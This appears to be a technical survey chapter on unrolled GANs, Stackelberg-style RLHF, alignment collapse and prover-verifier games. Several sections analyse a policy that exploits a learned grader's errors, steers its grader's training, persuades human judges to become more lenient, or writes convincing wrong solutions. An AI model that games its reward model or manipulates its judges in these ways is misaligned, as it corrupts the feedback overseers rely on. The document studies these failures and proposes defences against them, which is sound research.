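Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced the method. Before each generator update, they simulate $K$ gradient steps of the discriminator, starting from its current parameters $\phi$:

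$$\phi^0=\phi,\qquad \phi^{k+1}=\phi^k+\eta\,\frac{\partial V(\theta,\phi^k)}{\partial\phi^k}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters, $V$ for the GAN objective and $\eta$ for the step size. The generator then minimises a surrogate objective, which is $V$ evaluated at the simulated discriminator:

$$V_K(\theta,\phi)=V\big(\theta,\phi^K(\theta,\phi)\big)$$

The simulated discriminator trains on the generator's samples, so $\phi^K$ depends on $\theta$. The chain rule therefore gives a gradient with two parts:

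$$\frac{dV_K}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{direct term}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial V}{\partial\phi^K}\,\frac{d\phi^K}{d\theta}}_{\text{reaction term}}$$

When $K=0$, $\phi^K$ equals $\phi$ and the reaction term is zero, so this is ordinary training. As $K$ grows, $\phi^K$ approaches the discriminator's best response, so $V_K$ approaches the objective of a generator that leads in a Stackelberg game.

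Metz and colleagues use the simulated steps only to update the generator, then discard them and give the real discriminator one ordinary step. Goodfellow's group had already suggested running several real discriminator steps before each generator step, but that method uses only the direct term of the generator's gradient.

A small zero-sum game shows what the reaction term adds. Let $V=\theta\phi-\frac12\phi^2$, so that the discriminator's best response is $\phi=\theta$. Each simulated step closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap between $\phi$ and $\theta$. With $a=(1-\eta)^K$ for the share of the gap that remains after $K$ steps,

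$$\text{direct term}=(1-a)\,\theta+a\,\phi,\qquad \text{reaction term}=a(1-a)(\theta-\phi)$$

For $\eta=0.1$, the reaction term is 0.09 times the gap after one step, peaks at about 0.25 times the gap after seven, and falls to 0.005 after fifty. The two terms sum to $(1-a^2)\theta+a^2\phi$, which is the direct term after $2K$ steps. In this game, simulating $K$ discriminator steps and differentiating through them gives the generator the same gradient as taking $2K$ real discriminator steps.

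Without the $\frac12\phi^2$ penalty, this is the $\theta\phi$ game that cycles. In that game, unrolling adds $2K\eta\theta$ to the generator's gradient. A quadratic penalty on $\theta$ would add a term of the same form, and that penalty is enough to stop the cycling.

### What unrolling did for images

Metz and colleagues first trained a small GAN on data drawn from eight normal distributions arranged in a circle. The ordinary generator moved around the circle, covering only one distribution at a time. With ten unrolling steps, it quickly spread over all eight and settled there. They also gave the generator the simulated discriminator without differentiating through the simulation, which drops the reaction term. The full method did better than this version.

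A harder test paired a recurrent generator, which drew handwritten digits one column at a time, with a very different discriminator, a standard image classifier. Under ordinary training, the generator collapsed and rotated through digit-like blobs. With 20 unrolling steps, it appeared to cover all the digits.

To count what a generator misses, they stacked three random digits into the colour channels of one image, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. They drew 25,600 samples from each trained generator and used a digit classifier to count how many combinations appeared. Generators of ordinary size found all 1,000 without unrolling, so they used smaller networks:

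| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Unrolling helped most when the discriminator was weakest. Metz and colleagues think unrolling effectively increases the discriminator's capacity, since the simulated steps let it react to the generator's current mistakes.

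In a test with randomly coloured digits, generators trained with one lookahead step matched the true range of colours less well than generators trained with none, at all three network sizes. The researchers suspect that the single step introduced oscillations. Generators trained with five steps did better than those trained with none at every size.

On CIFAR-10 photographs, the generated images looked equally good with and without unrolling, so the researchers searched for the inputs that made each generator most closely reproduce real training images. Of four versions, the one with ten unrolling steps gave the closest match for 61% of the images, and the one without unrolling did so for less than 1%.

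The compute needed for each generator update grows in proportion to $K$. Simulating a grader with billions of parameters would also require keeping the intermediate states in memory.

GAN researchers have since found other ways to cover the 1,000 combinations. In a different setup, *VEEGAN* (2017) reported that an unrolled GAN covered only 48.7 and its own method covered 150. *PacGAN* (2017) reached all 1,000 in every trial by having the discriminator judge several samples together. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) also reached all 1,000, without unrolling. Unrolling still matters for training a policy against a learned grader because of its reaction term, which behaves differently when the two models aren't opponents.

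### When the reaction term vanishes

The reaction term is the product of how much the leader's payoff depends on the follower's parameters and how much those parameters depend on the leader's choice. If either is zero, anticipating the follower's response makes no difference.

In a zero-sum game, when the follower has converged to its best response, the gradient of its payoff in $\phi$ is zero. The leader's payoff is the exact negative, so its gradient in $\phi$ is zero too. Metz and colleagues cite Danskin's 1967 result for this. Their surrogate therefore gives the same gradient as ordinary training both when $K=0$ and when the discriminator has fully converged. This match holds only for small steps, and a generator that keeps training against one frozen optimal discriminator still collapses.

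A reference-trained grader isn't exactly the policy's opponent, because the policy trains on the raw score. But the reaction term still vanishes if the grader can represent any function. Its best response is $r^*(y)=\log p(y)-\log\pi(y)$ plus a constant, and only the $\log\pi$ part changes with the policy. The policy's average score therefore gets a reaction term of

$$-\sum_y\pi(y)\,\frac{d\log\pi(y)}{d\theta}=-\sum_y\frac{d\pi(y)}{d\theta}=0$$

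because probabilities always sum to 1. An ideal reference-trained grader that converges between policy updates gives the policy nothing to anticipate.

A label-trained grader and the policy have different objectives, so a change in $\phi$ can raise or lower the policy's score even at the grader's best response. The term added by anticipating the grader's update is still zero if the grader has unlimited capacity and data, because $\phi$ then doesn't depend on the policy. For a real label-trained grader, $\phi$ usually affects the policy's score and the policy usually affects $\phi$.

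### A grader with one parameter

Let a response be a positive number $y$, for example how detailed it is. Its true utility is $U(y)=2y-y^2$, which peaks at $y=1$ and is back to 0 at $y=2$. The grader's score is $r=\phi y$, so it can only treat detail as always good or always bad. It minimises its squared error on the policy's current output:

$$L=\tfrac12\big(\phi y-U(y)\big)^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad\phi^*(y)=2-y$$

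The fitted grader is exactly right at the policy's output and wrong almost everywhere else.

A policy that ignores retraining treats $\phi$ as fixed. The slope of its score is $\phi$, so it adds detail as long as $\phi$ is positive. Each round of retraining lowers $\phi$, and the policy and grader settle at $y=2$ and $\phi=0$, with a utility of 0. This is also the only Nash equilibrium. When $\phi=0$, every response scores 0, so the policy can't gain by changing, and $\phi=0$ is the grader's best fit at $y=2$.

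A policy that anticipates retraining maximises $\phi^*(y)\,y=(2-y)\,y$, which is $U(y)$ itself. It rests at $y=1$ with a utility of 1. The reaction term here is $y\cdot\frac{d\phi^*}{dy}=-y$, and it cancels the direct term at exactly that point:

| $y$ | $\phi$ after retraining | Direct term | Reaction term | Total | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
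| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The anticipating policy doesn't need to predict the grader's whole response. If it simulates $K$ gradient steps of size 0.1, it comes to rest here:

| Simulated grader steps | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting $y$ | 2 | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.14 | 1 |
| True utility | 0 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1 |

In the zero-sum game, the reaction term faded as $K$ grew. Here more simulated steps keep moving the policy closer to the best response.

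With a better grader, the policy would not need to anticipate the next update. If the score were $\phi_1y+\phi_2y^2$ and the training data contained at least two different values of $y$, the grader would learn $U$ exactly, and an ordinary policy would also stop at $y=1$.

### Parameter steering and alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues derived the reaction term for repeated RLHF, which they call the parameter-steering term. They make the policy the leader, as do two earlier methods described in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) instead makes the grader's designer the leader.

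Their derivation solves a practical problem. Metz and colleagues could differentiate through the generator's samples, which isn't possible with text. A policy can still affect the grader by making some responses more common in its training data. Statisticians measure that effect with an influence function, which gives the change in a model's fitted parameters when one training example gets slightly more weight:

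$$I(y)=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\,\ell(y;\phi^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the grader's loss on response $y$, and $H$ is the Hessian of its total loss, the matrix of second derivatives. Let $\bar g$ be the gradient of the policy's average score with respect to $\phi$. The product of the two measures how much training on $y$ would raise the policy's average score. Gauthier and colleagues proved that a policy that leads the game should train on the effective reward

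$$\tilde r(y)=r_{\phi^*}(y)+\langle\bar g,\,I(y)\rangle$$

This correction is a single number for each response, so developers can add it to the score and leave the rest of the training method unchanged.

In the one-parameter example, suppose the policy is at $y=1$, where $\phi=1$. A more detailed response with $y=1.1$ has a score of 1.1 but a true utility of 0.99. Training the grader on it would lower $\phi$ and therefore the policy's average score, so its correction is $-0.12$ and its effective reward is 0.98. The response at $y=1$ keeps its reward of 1, so the policy stays there.

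Standard training omits the correction for the grader's next update. This can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the grader's errors and retraining the grader on the resulting responses sustains the problem. By the time the grader has corrected one overestimate, the policy has moved to a region where the grader is wrong again.

A version of this has been proved for a linear grader, under conditions on the learning rate and the shape of the utility. In that proof, the policy fully best-responds in every round and is penalized for large outputs. It can only move along the line defined by the grader's initial weights, and it always stops beyond the best point on that line.

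### Three versions of the correction

The exact correction requires the inverse of $H$, which is far too large to compute for a neural network, and the true utility, which developers don't know. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose two approximations, scaled by a coefficient $\gamma$:

| Version | What it adds to the score of response $y$ | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\langle\bar g,I(y)\rangle$ | The inverse Hessian and the true utility |
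| Relaxed | $-\big(r_\phi(y)-U(y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\rVert^2$ | The true utility |
| Lookahead | $r_{\phi_t}(y)-r_{\phi_{t-1}}(y)$ | The grader's current and previous versions |

The relaxed version replaces $H$ with the identity matrix and considers only how training on a response changes the score of that same response. It lowers the scores of responses the grader overrates and raises the scores of responses the grader underrates. The lookahead version estimates these errors from the grader's last update. If retraining just lowered a response's score, the grader was probably overrating it. For graders that train on comparisons, similar formulas use the grader's overconfidence in preferring one response to another.

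The relaxed correction amounts to one step of unrolling, with $\gamma$ as the size of the simulated step. In the one-parameter example, the policy settles at $y=1.59$ when $\gamma=0.1$, as it does with a single simulated step of 0.1. With $\gamma=1$ it settles at the best response, $y=1$. With $\gamma=10$ it overshoots to $y=0.53$, where the utility is 0.78. The right $\gamma$ depends on the curvature that the relaxed version leaves out, so developers have to tune it.

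Gauthier and colleagues first tested the relaxed version in a simulation with a known utility function. The policy chose a point in ten dimensions, the utility had one narrow peak, and the grader was a network with two layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, the ordinary policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. The result held across five random seeds.

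Ordinary training largely avoided the collapse when the grader had two layers of 256 units. It also came close to the peak when the grader kept training on every response collected. Storing up to 500 recent responses instead of one didn't reliably help. These results agree with the analysis of the reaction term, which disappears when the grader has enough capacity and data.

The theory's main assumption, that the grader's loss is strongly convex, failed at all 81 points checked in the simulation. Even so, the relaxed correction pointed in nearly the same direction as the one that uses the inverse Hessian, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means the same direction).

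### The test on a language model

The policy in the language-model test was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, it wrote eight short responses to one prompt, and the researchers picked the one with the highest score or the highest corrected score. They updated the grader on a comparison between that response and one from a frozen copy of the original model, then fine-tuned the policy on the chosen response.

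The trained policies answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the answers without being shown which policy wrote them.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
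| Relaxed against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Accuracy on a broad knowledge test, MMLU, was about 49% for all three policies, so neither correction cost general ability.

The lookahead result is more relevant because developers could use this version without knowing the true utility, but the evidence for it is weak. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, and all the training runs used a single random seed. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057.

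The relaxed version queries the oracle, the source of the preference labels, about all eight candidates before choosing one. It wouldn't have this advantage in practice. Standard training uses the oracle only to label the response already chosen, so some of the relaxed version's gain may come from the extra information and not from anticipating the grader.

The oracle was the same frozen copy of the original model, and it chose whichever response had the higher probability per word under that model. The "true utility" in this test is therefore closeness to the policy's starting model. A correction based on that utility pulls the policy back towards its starting point, much as a KL penalty does, and this could also help on TruthfulQA. Adding the original model to the comparison would help separate this pull from the correction's intended effect.

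The researchers trained only the last layer of the grader. As a result, the correction takes little compute, and the whole experiment took about ten hours on a laptop. But training only the last layer also limits the grader's capacity, and in their simulations collapse was most severe when capacity was limited. If they had trained the whole grader, there might have been less collapse for the correction to fix.

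### Does anticipation reward steering the grader?

The effective reward includes a bonus for any response that would train the grader to give the policy higher scores. A policy optimized for this bonus might learn to corrupt its grader.

Whether anticipating the grader's update leads the policy to maximise true utility depends on what the grader's average score measures. Suppose the grader minimises squared error on the policy's own responses and includes an adjustable constant term. At the best fit, its errors average to zero, so the policy's average score equals the average true utility of its responses. A policy that anticipates this fit therefore maximises average true utility, minus any KL penalty, even if the grader is wrong about most individual responses. The one-parameter grader has no constant term, but it fits the policy's single output exactly, so the result is the same.

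If something keeps the grader from fitting its data, the policy can gain by steering. Suppose that the developers discourage large parameters by adding $\frac12\phi^2$ to the loss:

$$L=\tfrac12\big(\phi y-U(y)\big)^2+\tfrac12\phi^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad\phi^*(y)\,y=\frac{y^2}{1+y^2}\,U(y)$$

The penalty shrinks every score, but it shrinks the scores of detailed responses less. The grader's score is half the true utility at $y=1$ and 62% of it at $y=1.28$. The anticipating policy therefore trades some true utility for less shrinkage and settles at $y\approx1.28$. Its score rises from 0.50 to 0.57, while its true utility falls from 1 to 0.92.

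Anticipating the grader's update does lead to steering, but it lowers utility much less than ignoring the update does. A policy that ignores the update still ends at $y=2$, where the utility is 0. Increasing the penalty moves the anticipating policy further, but never beyond $y=1.5$, where the utility is 0.75.

Graders that learn from comparisons offer less protection. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't tie the average score to average quality. A policy that anticipates the grader's next update could, in principle, favour responses that lead the grader to raise all its scores together. The usual policy update subtracts the average score of each group of responses, but this wouldn't remove the incentive, because the correction for the grader's next update would already be part of each response's reward.

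### When the policy can influence the labels

So far we have assumed that the labels measure true utility, whatever the policy does. Human judges are less reliable, and a policy can influence their labels in two ways.

A response can mislead the judge about its quality. Suppose detail impresses judges, so they label a response $2y-y^2+y$ when its true utility is $2y-y^2$. The grader fits $\phi=3-y$. The ordinary policy settles at $y=3$, where true utility is −3. The anticipating policy maximises the label and settles at $y=1.5$, where true utility is 0.75, so it still exploits the judge but does less damage.

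A response can also change how the judge labels later responses, for example by gradually persuading the judge to be more lenient. Suppose the policy puts effort $m$ into this, which lowers the response's quality by $\frac12m^2$ and raises every later label by $gm$, where $g$ measures how easily the judge is persuaded. Suppose also that the grader scores the loss of quality correctly and adds a constant equal to the judge's current leniency. The ordinary policy treats that constant as fixed, so effort only lowers its score and it chooses $m=0$. The anticipating policy accounts for the constant rising with $m$ and chooses $m=g$.

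Combining this with the original example, the ordinary policy ends with a true utility of 0 and the anticipating one with $1-\frac12g^2$. Anticipation raises true utility if $g$ is below about 1.4 and lowers it if $g$ is above that. With $g=2$, the anticipating policy's true utility is −1, although its score is 3.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this incentive in general, for an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. The learning process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it expects to learn. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter.

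Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who chooses a career by asking a parent. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 and being a doctor gives 1. If the child already knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask means choosing the reward. The child asks the mother even if doing so lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, because 9 is more than 1. They call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and proved that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the best policy to do this.

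They also trained simple agents on a grid version of the problem. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned never to ask. It stayed formally uncertain and went straight for the banker's money. It expected a reward of 4.9, but its reward under the correct function was −0.1.

By their definition, even the one-parameter grader is riggable, because the policy's choice of $y$ determines $\phi$. The anticipating policy also sacrifices reward in their sense, because it stays at $y=1$ although $y=1.5$ would score higher under every positive $\phi$. The sacrifice makes the policy better, since every such $\phi$ gives the wrong score to responses far from the policy's own. So giving up reward isn't by itself a sign of manipulation, and we need to check whether the labels still measure quality after the policy has adapted to them.

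A policy may learn to anticipate the grader's next update even if nobody adds a correction for it to the objective. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tasks in which a learner can improve its later performance by changing its own future data. In one, a learner has to predict two random numbers, and a deliberately bad prediction of one makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent didn't exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often began to make the bad prediction, although the loss function hadn't changed.

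A simulated news recommender showed the same tendency. With the outer loop, it became accurate sooner but also changed its users' interests and the mix of users faster. The tendency can also arise without an outer loop. In three of five such runs, a simple reinforcement learner (Q-learning) failed a similar test even though it was meant to optimize only immediate reward.

Developers who co-train a policy and a grader often run several versions, compare their scores after many rounds and keep the best. If the final score comes from the co-trained grader or from judges that the policy has influenced, this outer loop favours policies that have made their graders or judges more generous. Comparing the versions with a separate, fixed set of judges would remove most of that selection pressure.

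Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own influence. This worked well on the small tasks but not in the news recommender. Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the reward as what the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed default behaviour. The agent can still influence the actual process, but it gains nothing from this.

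For a label-trained grader, a rough equivalent is a control group of judges who never see the policy's responses. The control group and the regular judges would rate the same fixed set of responses in every round. If the regular judges' ratings rise relative to the control group's, the policy has probably changed their standards, and developers can subtract the difference before they train the grader. A frozen AI judge with no memory between rounds can't become more lenient, so the policy can influence it only through responses that mislead it about their quality.

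## Which model should move first, and how fast should each learn?

A policy that anticipates the grader's next update is the leader in a Stackelberg game. Developers can also make the grader lead by fixing it and training the policy against it until the score stops rising. If a zero-sum game has a pure Nash equilibrium, the order of moves doesn't change the payoffs. Otherwise, the player who moves second gains from knowing the other's choice.

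### Order of play with two exploits

In the game with two exploits and one patch, an honest answer scores $h$, which was 0.6 in one version and 0.4 in the other. An unpatched exploit scores 1 for the policy and adds 1 to the grader's loss.

Suppose the policy leads, using exploit A with probability $a$ and exploit B with probability $b$. The grader patches the more common one, so the policy's score is

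$$h(1-a-b)+\min(a,b)$$

The policy's best way to cheat is to use exploits A and B equally often, which gives an average reward of 0.5. It therefore responds honestly when $h=0.6$ and always cheats when $h=0.4$. If it had to give the same response every time, it would respond honestly even at $h=0.4$, because the grader would patch whichever exploit it used.

Now suppose the grader leads and must commit to one patch. The policy uses the other exploit and scores 1. The grader can do much better by patching at random, as long as the policy can't see which patch it drew. If it patches A with probability $q$, the policy's better exploit scores the larger of $q$ and $1-q$ on average, which is at least 0.5.

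| Who leads | Outcome when honesty scores 0.6 | Outcome when honesty scores 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Always honest, grader's loss 0 | Half A and half B, loss 0.5 |
| Grader with one patch | Always the unpatched exploit, loss 1 | Always the unpatched exploit, loss 1 |
| Grader that patches at random | Always honest, loss 0 | Always cheats, loss 0.5 |

A neural network with fixed parameters gives each response one score, so a grader that moves first is normally in the same position as the grader with a single patch.

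Order also matters in the ten-image GAN, where covering all ten images is the generator's best strategy only if it moves first. Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) recount in *Two-Timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* that GAN researchers have blamed mode collapse on training that solves the game in the wrong order.

### Local minimax points

Gradient training only explores the neighbourhood of its current parameters, so researchers use local versions of these equilibria. Let the leader choose $x$ to minimise $f(x,y)$ and the follower choose $y$ to maximise it. At a local Nash equilibrium $(x^*,y^*)$, neither player gains from a small move on its own:

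$$f(x^*,y)\;\le\; f(x^*,y^*)\;\le\; f(x,y^*)$$

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *Minmax Optimization*, proposed the local minimax point, which lets the follower react before judging the leader's move:

$$f(x^*,y)\;\le\; f(x^*,y^*)\;\le\;\max_{\|y'-y^*\|\le \rho(\delta)} f(x,y')$$

This must hold for all $x$ and $y$ within distance $\delta$ of the point, for every small enough $\delta$. The follower's allowed reaction $\rho(\delta)$ must shrink to zero as $\delta$ does. Every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point, but the reverse is false. Take

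$$f(x,y)=-x^2+2xy-\tfrac12y^2$$

At $(0,0)$, a leader who assumes that $y$ stays at 0 gains by moving, because $f(x,0)=-x^2$ falls in both directions. But the follower's best response to $x$ is $y=2x$, and $f(x,2x)=x^2$, so a leader who expects this response stays at 0. The point is therefore a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium.

The definition of a local minimax point requires the follower's reaction to be small, so it suits a grader that continues training from its current parameters. A grader retrained from scratch may reach quite different parameters, and the definition guarantees nothing about how the policy does against it.

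### What unequal speeds can guarantee

In the example, let both players follow their gradients, with the follower learning $\tau$ times as fast:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=2x-2y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\tau(2x-y)$$

The pair converges to $(0,0)$ if $\tau>2$ and moves away from it if $\tau<2$. At equal speeds ($\tau=1$), it spirals outwards. At very large $\tau$, the follower stays at $y=2x$, so the leader descends $x^2$.

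Players that learn at equal speeds can also settle at a bad point. With $f=x^2+2xy+\frac12y^2$, they converge to $(0,0)$ at $\tau=1$, although the follower is at the minimum of a payoff it is trying to maximise. Once $\tau$ exceeds 2, they move away from this point. So a training loop that has stopped changing hasn't necessarily reached an equilibrium.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues proposed separate learning rates for a GAN's two networks in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium* (2017). In their proof, both learning rates shrink over time, but the generator's shrinks faster, so the discriminator eventually keeps up with the generator's changes. They also assume that the discriminator settles at a stable response to each generator, and that the generator settles when the discriminator responds this way. The first example above meets these conditions,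 yet its resting point isn't a local Nash equilibrium, so "local minimax point" describes the result better.

Jin and colleagues later showed that, as $\tau$ grows to infinity, the stable points of gradient training are exactly the local minimax points that pass a strict curvature test. Training needs a finite ratio, so Fiez and Ratliff (2020) looked for one in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*. They proved that a suitably regular resting point is stable for every $\tau$ above some finite $\tau^*$ if and only if it is a strict local minimax point, and that any other stable point becomes unstable above some finite ratio. They also showed how to compute both thresholds, extended the convergence result to noisy gradients, and showed that a GAN with a gradient penalty is stable near its equilibrium at any ratio, under assumptions similar to those of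 Mescheder and colleagues.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CelebA photographs, a faster discriminator could still improve both image quality and stability. The best ratio of learning rates depended on the strength of the penalty, so developers would have to tune the two together.

### Which assumptions fail for language models

The theorems apply only near an equilibrium. Computing $\tau^*$ requires second derivatives at that equilibrium, which nobody knows in advance for a large model. Two other assumptions are bigger problems.

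Fiez and Ratliff's result requires the follower's payoff to curve in every direction at the resting point. The $\theta\phi$ game has no such curvature. If $\phi$ learns $\tau$ times as fast as $\theta$, the quantity $\tau\theta^2+\phi^2$ stays constant, so the pair keeps circling at any ratio. Chae and colleagues proved that changing the speeds can't make plain gradient training settle at some local minimax points that lack this curvature. Their alternative is the extragradient method, in which each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies it from the original position. In the $\theta\phi$ game with equal steps of 0.1, this reduces the distance to the equilibrium to about 61% of its starting value after 100 steps, but each step takes two gradient computations.

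Graders probably have many flat directions, because a large network can usually fit its data with many different parameter settings, and the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change if every score for a prompt rises by the same amount. A small penalty on the size of the scores restores some curvature.

The theorems also assume a zero-sum game. In such a game, once the follower has converged, the leader's ordinary gradient already accounts for the follower's reaction, so a fast follower is enough to make the other player a leader. A grader trained on labels isn't the policy's opponent, so its speed alone may do nothing to make the policy a leader. Even if the one-parameter grader from the previous section refits completely after every tiny policy update, the policy still ends at $y=2$. It also needs the steering term to reach the leader's outcome at $y=1$.

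The exploit game lies between these cases. The policy's score equals $h$ times its share of honest answers plus the grader's loss, so on everything the grader controls, the two are exact opponents. Speed works here. Suppose that $h=0.6$, the reference model uses the three responses equally often, and $\beta=0.02$:

- If developers update the grader after every small policy step, it keeps A and B equally common and each is worth about 0.5. The policy settles at about 99% honest answers.
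- If they let the policy train to its optimum before each update, over 99.9% of its responses use the unpatched exploit. Each new patch moves it to the other one.

When the grader learns fast relative to the policy, the outcome is nearly the same as if the policy had moved first, and when the grader learns slowly, it is nearly the same as if the grader had moved first with a single patch.

### When the policy leads

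STA-RLHF (Makar-Limanov and colleagues, 2024) makes the language model the leader and the reward model the follower. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, STA-RLHF searches for the Stackelberg equilibrium by nested optimisation, with the follower's problem inside the leader's. The survey also describes SPAC (Ji and colleagues, 2024), which keeps this order but replaces the nested loops with a single-timescale procedure for data collected in advance. Gauthier and colleagues take their order of play from STA-RLHF.

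The same choice arises when a policy trains inside a learned simulation of its environment. In one version from *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the policy leads and learns slowly, while the simulation follows and learns very quickly.

*Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an imagined adversary that alters the preference data as the follower. The policy commits first, and the adversary then shifts the comparisons as harmfully as it can within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original data. Chu and colleagues proved that the policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible policy, grows at most in proportion to $\epsilon$, but the proof assumes convexity conditions that neural networks don't meet.

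Training started with 2,000 human-labelled comparisons, about a thirtieth of the full dataset, and the policy labelled the rest itself. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a 35.8% win rate on a standard benchmark with GPT-4 as judge. Having the policy move first protects it against errors in its labels, up to size $\epsilon$. No grader is retrained on the policy's responses, so the method gives little evidence about how a policy might exploit a learned grader.

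### When the grader leads

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, reverse the order. Their leader chooses the reward parameters $\nu$, and their follower is the policy that does best under that reward:

$$\max_\nu\; G\big(\nu,\theta^*(\nu)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\nu)=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r_\nu]$$

For RLHF, $G$ measures how well the reward predicts human choices between responses from the policy $\theta^*(\nu)$. Ordinary RLHF treats those responses as fixed data. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that this gives the wrong objective, because changing the reward changes the policy and therefore the responses people compare.

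Their algorithm takes $K$ policy steps for each reward step. The reward's gradient includes a term for how the best policy would change in response to the reward. This term plays the same role as the policy's steering term when the policy moves first. On simulated robots, the algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier approaches. They didn't test it on language models.

The objective can also distort the reward slightly. In the earlier example, judges prefer response A to B three times out of four, so an accurate grader scores A higher by 1.10, and the policy answers A 75% of the time when $\beta=1$. But when both sampled responses are identical, the judge's choice is a coin flip that no grader can predict. A leading grader can make such pairs less frequent by keeping the policy more varied. Its loss is lowest when it understates the gap at about 0.85, which makes the policy answer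 A only 70% of the time. A grader that leads therefore needs an objective that measures the quality of the resulting policy as well as the accuracy of the grader's predictions.

Computing the policy's reaction is also difficult. PARL assumes that each reward has a single best policy, and it uses second derivatives of the policy's objective. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) point out in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* that this approach requires strong convexity, which the standard reinforcement learning objective lacks. Their alternative adds a penalty to the leader's objective for the follower's shortfall from its best possible return, then optimises both players together using only first derivatives. They proved convergence for problems with finitely many states and actions. A KL penalty makes the best distribution of responses unique for a model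 that answers in one go, but many parameter settings may still produce that distribution.

### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains a prover to write solutions and a verifier to judge them. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) compares the possible orders of play. In its setup, the verifier answers a yes-or-no question, and the prover sends a message arguing for "yes" regardless of the correct answer. The prover's loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the verifier's probability of "yes".

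If the prover moves first, its best strategy is to reveal nothing. Suppose half the true answers are "yes". With useless messages, the verifier always assigns "yes" a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is $\log2\approx0.69$. If the messages let the verifier assign "yes" 80% when it is the true answer and 20% when it isn't, the prover's average loss rises to 0.92. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone".

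If the prover and verifier move at once, a verifier that ignores every message is part of a Nash equilibrium, because the prover then has no reason to send useful ones. An equilibrium is both necessary and sufficient for a reliable protocol only when the verifier leads and commits to its strategy before it sees the question. In one test, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to check that spot. The verifier remained reliable when the researchers froze it and optimised messages directly against it, a kind of freeze test that Farnia and Ozdaglar's GANs failed.

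#### The theorem for solutions to problems

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, extended this to written solutions. A verifier $v(x,z)$ gives solution $z$ to problem $x$ a score between 0 and 1. They wanted two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier gives each solution a score of 1.
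- **Soundness:** every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write gets a score of 0.

In this game, a helpful prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and a sneaky prover tries to convince it with incorrect ones. A prover always earns more for succeeding in its role than for failing, and a success earns more if the verifier gives it a higher score. The verifier minimises its classification error on an equal mix of both provers' solutions.

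Their theorem states that a verifier and helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they belong to an equilibrium in which the verifier leads. If the pair is complete and sound, the verifier makes no errors and neither prover can improve, so the pair belongs to such an equilibrium. Conversely, a leading verifier can achieve zero error by judging every solution correctly, so its error at equilibrium must be zero. The helpful prover must also get every problem right at equilibrium, because otherwise it would gain by switching to a correct solution. No incorrect solution can score above 0, because the sneaky prover would gain by using it.

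This proof depends on the sneaky prover. In the exploit game with $h=0.6$, the random grader has zero loss because the policy is honest, but it would still pass each exploit half the time. A prover rewarded for cheating would expose this.

The theorem assumes that provers can be any deterministic function and that a perfect verifier is available. A grader that can hold only one of two patches is never sound, whichever model moves first.

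#### Training in rounds

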